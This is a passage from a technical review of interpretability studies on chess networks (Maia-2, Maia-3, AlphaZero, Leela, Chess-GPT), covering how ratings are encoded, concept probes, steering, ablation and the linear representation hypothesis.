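The rating enters in the two attention blocks that follow. Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1,100 to 2,000 and above, and learns a vector of 128 numbers for each. It joins the vectors of the player to move and the opponent end to end, multiplies the result by a weight matrix W, and adds it to the attention queries:

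Q* = Q + (e(player), e(opponent)) · W

In attention, how well one token's query matches another token's key determines how much information the first token takes from the second. The rating therefore changes how Maia-2 combines the eight grids, but not the grids themselves. The network then averages the eight tokens into one vector h, and a linear policy head turns h into a logit for each move.

Tang and colleagues used rating categories because players' behaviour does not change in proportion to their rating. The 11 vectors do not have to lie on a line, or even in order. If they did lie on a line after training, that would be some evidence that training tends to produce a linear representation of skill, though in a case where the network is given the rating rather than having to infer it.

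A version trained without the attention blocks joins the rating vectors directly to the grids just before the output. It predicted 51.8% of human moves correctly, compared with 52.7% for the full design on the same data. If its output layer was linear, the rating could only shift each move's logit by an amount that didn't depend on the position. It could make an early queen move more likely for beginners in general, but not specifically where the move is a mistake. The drop of only 0.9 percentage points suggests that much of what a rating contributes to average accuracy is fairly crude.

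Maia-2's predicted move depends more on the mover's rating than on the opponent's. Changing the mover's rating altered the prediction in up to 22% of cases, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%.

### A straight line by design in Maia-3

Maia-3 borrows its method of encoding ratings from Allie, a 355-million-parameter transformer that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) describe in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Like Chess-GPT, Allie reads a game as a sequence of moves, but two extra tokens at the start give the players' ratings. Allie learns one vector for a rating of 500 and another for 3,000, and represents each rating in between as a weighted average of the two, based on how close it is to each. A separate token for every rating would have had too few games to learn from, and would not have reflected that 1,500 and 1,505 are almost the same.

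Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, use the same method for Maia-3, with endpoints at 0 and 5,000. The vector for a rating k, which has 128 numbers, is

e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

This can be rearranged as

e(k) = e(weak) + (k / 5000) · (e(strong) − e(weak))

In Maia-3, each additional 100 rating points moves a player's rating vector by 2% of the distance between two learned vectors, always in the same direction. The model attaches both players' rating vectors to each of its 64 tokens, one per square of the board. The rest of each token records what was on that square in the current position and the seven before it.

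The formula places the ratings on a straight line. Training sets only the two endpoints, so the line would exist even in an untrained network, as long as the endpoints differed. A linear probe that read the rating perfectly from Maia-3's input would therefore be no evidence that training produces linear representations of skill. Monroe and colleagues note that a plain number would give the network the same capacity. This is because the first layer multiplies e(k) by a weight matrix, which yields a constant vector plus k times another constant vector, just as it would if k itself were the input.

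Chess-GPT's skill direction differs from Maia-3's because Karvonen gave the model neither the player's rating nor a direction for it. Even in Maia-3, the formula guarantees that ratings lie on a straight line only at the input, and the non-linear layers that follow could bend that line.

Past moves help Maia-3 predict moves even though it is given the player's rating. In its 5-million-parameter version, accuracy was 54.0% with only the current position and 55.4% with seven past positions. The gain was largest at low ratings. Monroe and colleagues suggest that the history reveals something about the player. If so, Maia-3 could benefit from doing some of the inference that Chess-GPT has to do. But the last few moves can also reveal a plan in progress. Extending the history to 31 positions did not improve accuracy further. This seems to fit the second explanation better, although knowing the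 rating would also make much of the older evidence about skill redundant.

### Which chess facts survive a low rating

A network that plays badly at a low rating may fail to represent something important in the position, or may represent it and choose a bad move anyway. Jiao and colleagues designed their November 2026 study of Maia-2 to distinguish these possibilities.

The study used 1,147,280 positions in which Maia-2 plays a blunder at the lowest rating, switches to the engine's best move at some higher rating, and never switches back. A blunder here is a move that lowers the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move. In every test, both players had the same rating.

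Next they wrote programs to check each position for 172 concepts. Of these, 128 concern single squares, such as whether a piece on e4 has more attackers than defenders. The rest cover the safety of kings and queens, forks, pins, and structural features such as a pair of bishops. Each concept is either present or absent on the current board, regardless of the rating given to Maia-2.

For every concept and rating category, Jiao and colleagues trained a linear probe on the average of the eight tokens after each attention block. They used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would score 50%. The probes' average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy for a single concept varied little across the 11 rating categories, with an average standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points.

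The probes could be equally accurate at every rating even if the model stored the concepts along different directions for each one. To check this, they applied the probes for each rating to the activations for all the others without retraining. The average accuracy was still about 95.5%. In the hardest case, probes from the highest rating scored about 93% on activations from the lowest, so their error rate rose from roughly 4% to 7%. The representation shifts somewhat with rating, and shifts smoothly more as the difference in rating grows, but most of the information stays along the same directions.

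Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. The convolutional network never receives the rating, so it computes the same grids for beginners and experts, and the residual stream carries them forward unless the attention blocks overwrite them. Training also rewards preserving facts about the board, because besides the human move, Maia-2 has to predict every legal move from the final vector h, and those moves are the same at every rating.

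The concepts also leave out how to judge a position overall, which is the knowledge weak players most obviously lack. Tang and colleagues had already probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position and found it easier to decode at high ratings than at low ones. Simple facts, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, were equally easy to decode at all ratings. A low rating may therefore weaken the model's evaluation of a position without affecting its representation of simple facts about the board.

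The engine's evaluation could also be less readable at low ratings because it matters less for predicting the result of the game, which the vector h is also used to predict. A winning position is less likely to lead to a win between beginners. Under either explanation, the results for the 172 concepts don't show that a low rating leaves all of Maia-2's chess knowledge intact. Jiao and colleagues limit their claim to facts about the current board and suggest extending the tests to plans over several moves.

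### Recovering the better move

If the facts are still there, using them differently might produce better moves. Jiao and colleagues tried two ways to do this. In one, they retrained only the policy head, which holds 8.2% of the network's weights. In the other, they kept all the weights fixed and amplified sparse autoencoder features that responded to the relevant concept. The table gives the percentage of test positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move.

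| Stated rating | Original | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Policy head retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1,200–1,399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1,400–1,599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1,600–1,799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1,800–1,999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The steep rise in the first column is partly due to how the positions were chosen. Only positions with a blunder at ratings below 1,100 qualified, so the original accuracy at those ratings is zero by definition. Changing the move there cannot lower accuracy, which may explain why even random features brought a small gain.

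Retraining the head nearly closed the gap between ratings. It also reduced blunders from 52.5% to 8.0% at ratings where the original network had not yet found the best move. But Jiao and colleagues trained the head to predict the best move in each position, whatever the stated rating. The retrained head is in effect a linear probe for the best move, so the original network does not necessarily use the information that the head reads.

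Two of their controls address parts of this problem. When they trained the head only on activations from the highest rating, it still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, so its success there does not depend on training with low-rated activations. They also trained a separate head for each of 71 concepts and tested each on positions chosen for the other concepts. At ratings of 1,200 and above, these mismatched heads did worse on average than the original head, so retraining had not simply produced a better player.

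The 82.8% in the second control probably overstates how well a low-rated Maia-2 could play if it used its own activations better. A position counted for a concept only if the best move dealt with that concept, for example by saving a threatened piece on e4. A head trained only on such positions can learn that the best move always saves the piece on e4. The test positions passed the same filter, so this shortcut also works there, but it would make the head less accurate on positions chosen for other concepts. Training one head for all the concepts and testing it on positions without this filter would give a fairer figure.

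Feature steering is weaker but in some ways more convincing. It multiplies the strength of up to 20 features by a factor between 2 and 20. Inactive features stay at zero, so the method can only amplify what the network has already computed for that position. After steering, the average accuracy of the concept probes differed by less than one point, so the better moves did not come from a large change in how well the probes could read the concepts. However, the experimenters chose which concept to amplify knowing that the best move dealt with it. Amplifying another concept present in the same position would be a stricter control than amplifying random features.

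Jiao and colleagues caution that recovering the best move by retraining the policy head does not show that the original mechanism is in the head. The original head is linear, is the same at all ratings and receives no rating of its own. Changing the rating can therefore reverse the choice between the best move and the blunder only by moving h along the difference between the head's weights for the two moves. The attention blocks must produce that shift, because the rating enters the network there. The retrained head recovers the best move by giving less weight to the shift, or more weight to other information in h, so its success doesn't show how the attention blocks create the shift.

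### Deeper attention heads at higher ratings

Where a rating takes effect inside a network is the subject of a September 2026 study of Maia-3. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used the 23-million-parameter version, which has eight layers of 16 attention heads. The method, ablation, removes one head's output and records how much the logit of a chosen move changes. Litman repeated this for all 128 heads at 19 ratings from 700 to 2,500 and calculated the average depth at which heads matter:

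depth = sum of (layer × size of change) / sum of (size of change)

Suppose that removing the heads in layer 2 changes a move's logit by 1.0 in total, and removing those in layer 5 changes it by 0.5. The average depth is (2 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 3.0. If the effect of layer 5 doubles, the average becomes 3.5, even though the effect of layer 2 is unchanged.

The main test used forks that attack the king and queen at once, in positions where the fork was Maia-3's top move at every rating. Between ratings of 700 and 2,500, the average depth increased by 0.52 layers for pawn and rook forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.88 for knight forks. It increased at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces, and a permutation test gave p < 0.001 for each piece.

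One attention head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at all ratings. For knight forks, as the rating rose, two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times more influential, and they accounted for 30% of the total effect at a rating of 2,500. A higher rating therefore seems to add computation in later layers while leaving the early computation in place.

The rating has an uneven effect inside the network. Each 100-point step moves the input by the same amount along a straight line, but the first four steps, from 700 to 1,100, account for 47% to 69% of the increase in depth, depending on the piece.

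Litman's comparison of chess puzzles gives no evidence that the extra depth reflects calculation further ahead, since checkmates in one, two and three moves showed similar shifts. The depth also does not simply follow the network's confidence in a move. As the rating rose, blunders became less probable, but their average depth still increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. Quiet moves, which attack nothing, also depended on deeper heads. Part of the effect is therefore general, but some tactics shifted more. Knight forks moved 0.51 layers further than the best other move in the same positions.

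The general shift to deeper heads at higher ratings could be an artifact of how Litman measured a head's importance. A head that raised the logits of all moves equally would count as important without changing the probability of any move. If deeper heads do more of this at high ratings, every kind of move would appear to shift deeper. Ablating the heads again and measuring the log-odds between the fork and the best alternative would exclude this explanation. Litman also showed that a fork's logit reaches 75% of its final value later in the network at higher ratings, which supports the result, but this measure too uses the logit of a single move.

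Ablation also gives little information about what a head computes. In an earlier post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, Litman showed that a head in the 5-million-parameter Maia-3, first interpreted as a fork detector, mainly suppresses pointless knight moves. Removing the head had lowered the logit of knight forks by 2.78, while no other head in its layer had an effect above 0.14. Litman revised the interpretation after finding that removing the head hardly affected forks by pawns and running further tests. The average depth in the later study is sounder than a label for a single head, because it doesn't depend on what any of the heads do.

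### What carries over to Chess-GPT

If a rating can change Maia-2's move while facts about the board stay readable along the same directions, adding a skill vector might also change how Chess-GPT uses its internal board without improving the board itself. Karvonen got the best result for raising the larger model's skill by editing its last five layers, and the board is already most readable at the first of these, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, board probes run on the edited model should be as accurate as before, even though the model's results improve.

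The comparison between Maia-2 and Chess-GPT is weaker for games with random openings. Chess-GPT computes the board and estimates skill in the same layers, from the same characters, so a strange opening could lower its skill estimate and make its internal board less accurate at the same time. Maia-2 receives the correct board at every rating, so it cannot fail in this way. Its stable probes therefore don't show that Chess-GPT's board stays accurate after a random opening. Measuring the accuracy of Chess-GPT's board probes after such openings would test this directly.

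Litman's results are harder to apply to Chess-GPT. In Maia-3, deep heads play a greater role at high ratings, which resembles Karvonen's proposal that Chess-GPT's skill estimate affects its choice of move in the final layers. But Maia-3 has the rating from its first layer, whereas a probe can recover little about skill from the 8-layer Chess-GPT before layer 5. Skill may affect Chess-GPT's moves late only because the model can't estimate it earlier. A comparable effect in Chess-GPT would also be difficult to detect, because the average depth in Maia-3 increases by only 0.05 to 0.12 layers, depending on the piece, between ratings of 1,500 and 2,000, which is roughly the gap between Karvonen's weak and strong groups.

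Allie would be better for comparing the two kinds of model, because it reads moves as Chess-GPT does and also receives the ratings. Zhang and colleagues tested it on games of random moves, but measured only whether its top move was legal, which it was 99.9% of the time, and 96.6% when the king was in check. A test of whether Allie also infers skill could use positions that both weak and strong players have reached by different moves, and give it the same stated rating each time. If it predicted weaker moves after the weak players' games, it would be estimating skill from the moves even though the input already contains the rating.

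## Concept probes in AlphaZero

Chess-GPT, Allie and the Maia models all learned to predict human moves. People think about threats, material and king safety when they play, so a network might represent these concepts only because it imitates people. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a useful check because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It became stronger than any human player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in the program's neural network.

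### The network

AlphaZero's network receives the position itself, as a stack of 8×8 grids. Twelve grids mark where each kind of piece stands, six for the player to move and six for the opponent, and two more record repetitions of the position. The stack holds these 14 grids for each of the last eight positions, plus seven grids for the side to move, castling rights and move counts, for a total of 14 × 8 + 7 = 119. The board is always oriented toward the player to move, so the input already uses the "mine" and "yours" labels that made linear probes work on Othello-GPT.

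The grids then pass through 20 residual blocks. If z(l) stands for the activations after block l, then for every block after the first

z(l) = ReLU(z(l−1) + g(z(l−1)))

where g is a pair of convolution layers and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each block outputs 8 × 8 × 256 activations, or 256 numbers for each square and 16,384 in all. As in a transformer, each block adds to the result of the previous one. But because ReLU follows every addition, the final activations are not an exact sum of the blocks' contributions. A convolution combines each square only with its neighbours, so it takes several blocks to relate a bishop in one corner to a king in the other.

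Two output heads take the activations of the last block as input. The policy head uses a softmax to assign a probability to each move. It covers 73 moves from each square: 56 along straight lines and diagonals (up to seven squares in eight directions), 8 knight moves, and 9 ways for a pawn to promote to something other than a queen. This gives 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 options, most of them illegal in any one position. The value head outputs a number between −1 and 1, the expected result of the game.

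The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), describes a further layer with a ReLU inside the policy head, just before the layer that computes the logits. The log-odds between two moves are linear in that layer's activations, but not in those of the 20 blocks that McGrath and colleagues probed.

### Learning from search

AlphaZero chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. The search returns to promising moves more often, and these visit counts give a probability π(a) for each move a. Training adjusts the network's own probabilities p(a) to match them. The loss is

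L = −[sum over all moves a of π(a) · log p(a)] + value and regularisation terms

Suppose the search gives one move a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. If the network gives each 0.5, the policy part of the loss is 0.69. This part reaches its minimum of 0.61 when the network's probabilities are also 0.7 and 0.3. Chess-GPT's loss has the same form, except that the target is 1 for the next character in the game record and 0 for all the others.

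The two networks differ more in the source of their targets. Chess-GPT's are fixed records of human games, while AlphaZero generates its own by running 800 search simulations for each move of its training games. Because the search looks ahead, its move probabilities are usually better than the network's own. The network is trained to match them, and the next search uses the improved network. McGrath and colleagues trained for a million steps of 4,096 positions each, and a newer network took over the self-play games every 1,000 steps. Training on these targets indirectly rewards the network for anticipating the consequences of a move, but a model of average human play needs to anticipate them only as far as people do.

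Self-play also removes the reason to estimate skill, because the same network plays both sides. The network improves gradually, but the training games at any time vary little in skill because only a million positions are stored. That is fewer than 250 steps' worth at 4,096 positions per step, so most of the data should come from one or two versions of the network.

### How the probes work

A concept in this study is any number that a program can compute from the network's input. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older version that judges positions using rules its programmers wrote by hand. These include scores for material, mobility, king safety and threats, and a total score for the position. They wrote another 116 functions, for example to detect forks, pins and isolated pawns, and to check whether the opponent could give checkmate if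 it were their turn.

For each concept c, they fitted a weighted sum of a block's activations by minimising

average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ · (sum of |w(i)| + |b|)

The first part is the squared error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the weights. For yes-or-no concepts, a logistic function first turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. Each probe was trained on up to 100,000 positions, with another 30,000 used to choose λ and 30,000 more to test the probe. The data for yes-or-no concepts contained equal numbers of positions with each answer, which left some rare concepts with only about 50,000 training positions.

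An unrestricted probe has 16,384 weights, so it could fit chance patterns in the training data. The L1 penalty prevents this by setting most of the weights to zero, but it can also make the probe less accurate for some concepts. McGrath and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a grid of activations that is positive on the square of a queen that can be captured and zero elsewhere. A plain sum over the 64 squares would detect the queen perfectly. A penalised probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are captured most often, and miss queens on other squares.

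The score for numerical concepts is r², the share of the variation in the concept that the probe explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so random guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

One control trains the same probes on the raw input. This is necessary because every concept is a function of the input, so layers cannot add information about it and can only make that information easier to extract with a weighted sum. Another control replaces the concept with random numbers. The probes scored zero everywhere on these, so they were not flexible enough to fit arbitrary values.

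McGrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for every block and for many versions of the network saved during training. They plotted the score for each concept as a surface, with the layer on one axis and the training step on the other, and called these what-when-where plots. One edge of each plot shows the scores for the raw input, at layer 0, and another shows the scores for the untrained network, at step 0. If training makes a concept linearly readable, the score is low along both edges and rises away from them.

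### What AlphaZero's layers contain

Stockfish's total score follows this pattern. Early in training, the probes could predict almost none of it. Their accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onward, r² was above 0.75 after ten blocks, which means the typical error was less than half the score's standard deviation. This is a close match for a network never trained on Stockfish's evaluations, but the predictions can still differ considerably from Stockfish's score.

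Many other concepts became readable from about 32,000 training steps. From then on, their scores rose quickly through the network's early blocks and levelled off, typically after block 10. AlphaZero's play changed in the same period. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the probability it gave to the four main replies to 1.e4 grew from 20% to 80%, and the version at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the version at 16,000. The exact timing would shift if newer networks took over the self-play games more or less often.

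The concept plots looked much the same in a second training run, although separate runs came to prefer different moves. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, two of four networks assigned about 90% probability to 3...Nf6, and the other two assigned well over 80% to 3...a6. The plots are therefore unlikely to be similar only because the networks played identically.

Some concepts appeared later in training or deeper in the network. Litman notes that the bishop pair (bishops on both colours of square) was clearest in the middle to late blocks and very late in training. The score for whether the opponent threatens mate rose through the whole network. A mate threat depends on the opponent's possible moves and the replies to them, so AlphaZero's network represents at least some consequences of unplayed moves, even without search.

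Probes predict Stockfish's scores for threats and material best from an early block of well-trained networks, and r² falls sharply in later blocks. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information for further computation and then either discards it or stores it in a nonlinear form. Another possible explanation is that the network has come to value threats and material differently from Stockfish. The probes for specific threats support this explanation, because they still accurately predicted whether the player to move could capture the opponent's queen.

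The L1 penalty is another possible cause, and the results for material show how it can mislead. One player's material count, with 1 point for a pawn and up to 9 for a queen, was easy to read at every layer, including the raw input. The difference between the two players' counts was readable only after training. But the difference is also a weighted sum of the input grids, with positive weights for one side's pieces and negative weights for the other's, so an unrestricted linear probe could read it perfectly from the raw input. Each player's own count is probably easier for a penalised probe because a few inputs, such as the number of moves played, give a fair estimate of it. A low score in this study can therefore mean that a concept is spread over many activations, rather than missing or nonlinear.

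The same caution applies to the concepts the probes failed to read. The number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as the player's bishop had a low score even at its peak, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Most of the failures involve pawns. There are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, so these concepts may need more weights than the penalty allows. McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that no value of r² definitively marks a concept as present.

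### When the probe disagrees with Stockfish

McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score from block 10, the worst 0.05% of predictions, or about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. These positions also lay close together in activation space. The pattern appeared in the first combination of concept, layer and training step that they examined, so it was not the result of a long search.

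"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" attributes the probe's errors on positions where a queen is about to be captured to a difference in how Stockfish and AlphaZero search. Stockfish extends its search until a sequence of captures is over, so its evaluation function doesn't need to recognise the threat. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the next capture into account. In these positions, the probe's prediction is arguably a better evaluation than the Stockfish score used as its label. Chess-GPT's board probes don't have this problem, because each square has only one correct label.

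These results show only what a probe can read. McGrath and colleagues write that concept methods "only represent correlation and not causation". Editing the board to test one concept at a time is difficult because concepts depend on one another. If a queen shields its king from a rook, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the activations avoids this problem but may produce unnatural states, as may the edits to Chess-GPT's board.

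### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without using labels. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rated lower, and computed a sparse direction along which the preferred line's activations scored higher at every step. Such a direction might represent the idea behind the plan, or it might fit only one position.

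Two filters removed more than 98% of the candidate directions. For the first, Schut and colleagues trained an early version of AlphaZero on example positions for each direction, and kept the direction only if this training helped the weaker network choose the stronger network's moves in new examples. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of the remainder, those that activations from AlphaZero's games described no better than activations from human games did.

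Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on some of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, by one to five puzzles.

The sample is small, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Since scores change by whole puzzles, an average gain of 0.85 with that split implies a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still fairly good evidence of improvement. But no comparison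 group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the grandmasters may have learned to expect unusual moves in general, a possibility that Schut and colleagues also raise.

Even a perfect result with grandmasters would not show that AlphaZero uses these directions. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), includes a more direct test, with labelled concepts. It uses a collection of puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme. For each theme's concept vector v, the edit was

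z′ = (1 − α) · z + α · β · (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) · v

where ‖z‖ is the length of z, α sets the strength of the edit, and β was 0.01. Amplifying a theme's vector could increase the share of that theme's puzzles that the policy head solved. Vectors that had identified their concept more accurately in new positions brought larger improvements.

The formula adds v but also shrinks the original activations by the factor 1 − α, which might change the preferred move by itself. At any given α, the shrinking is the same for accurate and inaccurate vectors, so it can't explain why the accurate ones helped more. This result is the closest AlphaZero counterpart to Karvonen's edits, although it concerns strategic themes rather than the location of a piece.

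### Future moves in Leela

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, has allowed researchers to run more causal tests. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a version whose network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network receives the board as 64 tokens, one per square, and learned from search results that an earlier network had produced. Jenner and colleagues switched off the search to test whether the network itself looks ahead.

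The study used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a smaller version of it does not. In a typical puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White checkmates with a rook on the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. If Leela chooses the sacrifice because of the mate that follows, information about the rook's destination should affect its choice.

To test this, they made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network. They then patched Leela as it processed the original position, replacing its activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. They measured how much this lowered the log-odds of the correct first move.

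Patching the destination of the third move at layer 10 reduced the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the destination of the first move and the altered square itself, patching the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. The replacement activations came from a real position, so this method is less disruptive than adding an artificial vector, but the mixture of two positions is still unnatural.

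Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Removing this connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the movement patterns of knights, bishops or rooks. Stopping the matching heads from carrying information away from the third move's destination lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles used for this test.

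A probe predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The probe multiplies the activations of two squares together, much as attention does, so it isn't linear, and its success doesn't show that the move could be predicted from a weighted sum of activations.

The puzzles favour look-ahead by design. In 83% of them, the first two moves end on the same square, usually because of a sacrifice, compared with 47% in the full collection. The effects are weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play. Look-ahead also does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that learned priors can override it in a chess-playing neural network.

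Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found readable features in a newer Leela network without using labels. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they replaced the network's attention and MLP layers with sparse approximations, which are related to the sparse autoencoders trained on Chess-GPT, and checked selected features against chess rules. One feature marks enemy pieces that a pawn can capture. It was right 97.0% of the time it was active, and it was active in 86.6% of the cases where it should have been. A feature for squares from which the enemy queen threatens mate scored 67.0% and 10.0% on the same two measures.

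Lin and colleagues tested how features affect Leela's output by suppressing them. In one position, Leela assigned a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that mates at once and 35.8% to a pawn capture. They traced this mistake to features that overweighted a pawn's defensive role. Few positions have been analyzed in such detail, but the analysis connects interpretable features to a specific mistake, which McGrath and colleagues' probes could not do.

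### AlphaZero and Chess-GPT compared

| | Chess-GPT | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The characters of the game so far | The last eight positions, castling rights and move counts |
| Training target | The next character of a human game | The search's move probabilities and the result, from self-play |
| Softmax options | 32 characters | 4,672 moves |
| Other output | None | Expected result of the game |
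| Activations per layer | 512 | 16,384 |
| Quantities probed | The contents of each square and White's rating | Evaluation scores, threats, forks, pins and pawn structure |
| Causal tests | Deleting a piece, and adding or subtracting a skill vector | Amplifying vectors for strategic themes |

The board probes that gave Chess-GPT's clearest result would reveal little in AlphaZero, because its input includes the position of every piece. The network only has to preserve this information, and it appears to do so. McGrath and colleagues followed one unit that responds to opposing pawns in the centre, and it behaved similarly in all 20 blocks. Mate threats in AlphaZero are a better counterpart to the board in Chess-GPT, because neither is given directly in the input, so the network has to compute it.

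AlphaZero has no counterpart to Chess-GPT's skill direction because its training offers no range of human ratings to infer. McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as a function of the position, so they could not have included player ratings among their concepts. But a probe trained to predict players' ratings from AlphaZero's activations on human games could provide a control that Karvonen's skill probe lacks. AlphaZero does not need to estimate human skill, so any success would come from differences between the positions that strong and weak players reach. If this probe did nearly as well as Karvonen's, high accuracy on Chess-GPT would be much weaker evidence that Chess-GPT estimates skill.

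AlphaZero's network learned from neither text nor human games, yet weighted sums of its activations match many concepts that people use. Linearly readable concepts therefore do not arise only when a network predicts the next token of human text. The match must come from something that AlphaZero's training shares with next-token training, such as the game itself, the layered structure of the networks or the form of the output.

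The comparison cannot separate these causes. In particular, it cannot isolate the effect of the softmax, because both networks use one to choose among options, so both have log-odds that are linear in some layer. In AlphaZero this is the extra layer inside the policy head. Schut and colleagues found that their vectors for labelled concepts were about as accurate there as in the last shared block. Accuracy was 99% in both for simple concepts about the pieces, and 77% and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. So the concepts were already readable before the layer to which the softmax argument directly applies. The softmax could still have shaped the earlier blocks, since training adjusts all the layers together.

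AlphaZero's value head further complicates the comparison with Chess-GPT. Stockfish's total score estimates who is winning, and the value head learned to predict the result of the game. The best-known probe result, an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score, therefore concerns a quantity very close to one of AlphaZero's training targets. Chess-GPT has no output that resembles a rating or the contents of a square. Training two copies of AlphaZero's network on the same positions, one with only the policy head and one with only the value head, would show which concepts depend on which output.

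Stockfish offers a partial substitute for that experiment. Since version 12, it has used a small neural network that outputs an evaluation of the position, with no softmax over moves. Schut and colleagues cite earlier work that used probes to find human-like concepts in this network, which suggests that readable concepts don't require a softmax over moves. However, *Chess AI* (2021) explains that the network learned to predict the output of Stockfish's older evaluation function at moderate search depth. Programmers wrote that function by hand using concepts such as piece placement and activity, so finding human concepts in the network is less surprising than finding them in AlphaZero.

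## What the log-odds explanations assume, and whether chess meets it

Softmax makes the log-odds at a network's output linear, but that alone does not mean that a quantity that is never an output option has a linear direction. Several theoretical papers try to derive directions for hidden concepts from next-token training. Their examples come from ordinary language, and no one appears to have tested the theorems on Chess-GPT. Whether the theorems apply to it therefore has to be deduced from published numbers, mainly its vocabulary size, the width of its residual stream and the accuracy of probes trained on it.

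### Concepts defined by pairs of tokens

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three versions of it. The first is that pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" all differ along one direction, the second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third is that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a central contribution of their paper is a measure of angles and lengths that unites the three.

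Their definition starts from the output. A concept is a hidden yes-or-no variable that depends on the context and influences the next token. Let Y(0) and Y(1) be two tokens that differ only in this concept. The concept has a direction g if, for every such pair,

u(Y(1)) − u(Y(0)) = α · g, with α > 0

where u is a token's row in the unembedding. The number α may vary from pair to pair, but g may not. If h is the last activation vector, it follows that

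log [p(Y(1)) / p(Y(0))] = α · (g · h)

Suppose α is 2 for "king" and "queen" and 3 for "man" and "woman". A context with g · h = 0.5 then has log-odds of 1 in favour of "queen" and 1.5 in favour of "woman", so the same weighted sum of activations measures the concept for both pairs.

Park and colleagues point out that a direction defined by token pairs has an advantage over an ordinary probe. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for gender could partly detect the language instead, whereas the token-pair direction would not. A skill direction defined this way would be valuable because Karvonen's skill probe may have mixed skill with the choice of opening.

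The definition assumes that the output token reveals the concept's value with certainty, as "king" reveals "male". Chess-GPT's characters do this only for facts about the move in progress: an "x" marks a capture, and an "N" at the start of a move means that a knight is moving. Neither reveals what stands on f3, and no character occurs only in the games of strong players. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) raises the same objection for truthfulness, which does not correspond to any particular pair of tokens.

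Park and colleagues define when a concept has a direction, but they don't claim that every readable quantity must meet the definition. The definition could be extended from single characters to whole moves, which reveal more about the board, but the theorem covers only one vector h. Chess-GPT writes a move in several steps and computes each character from a different h, so the log-odds of two moves are a sum over several vectors.

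### Two routes to parallel directions

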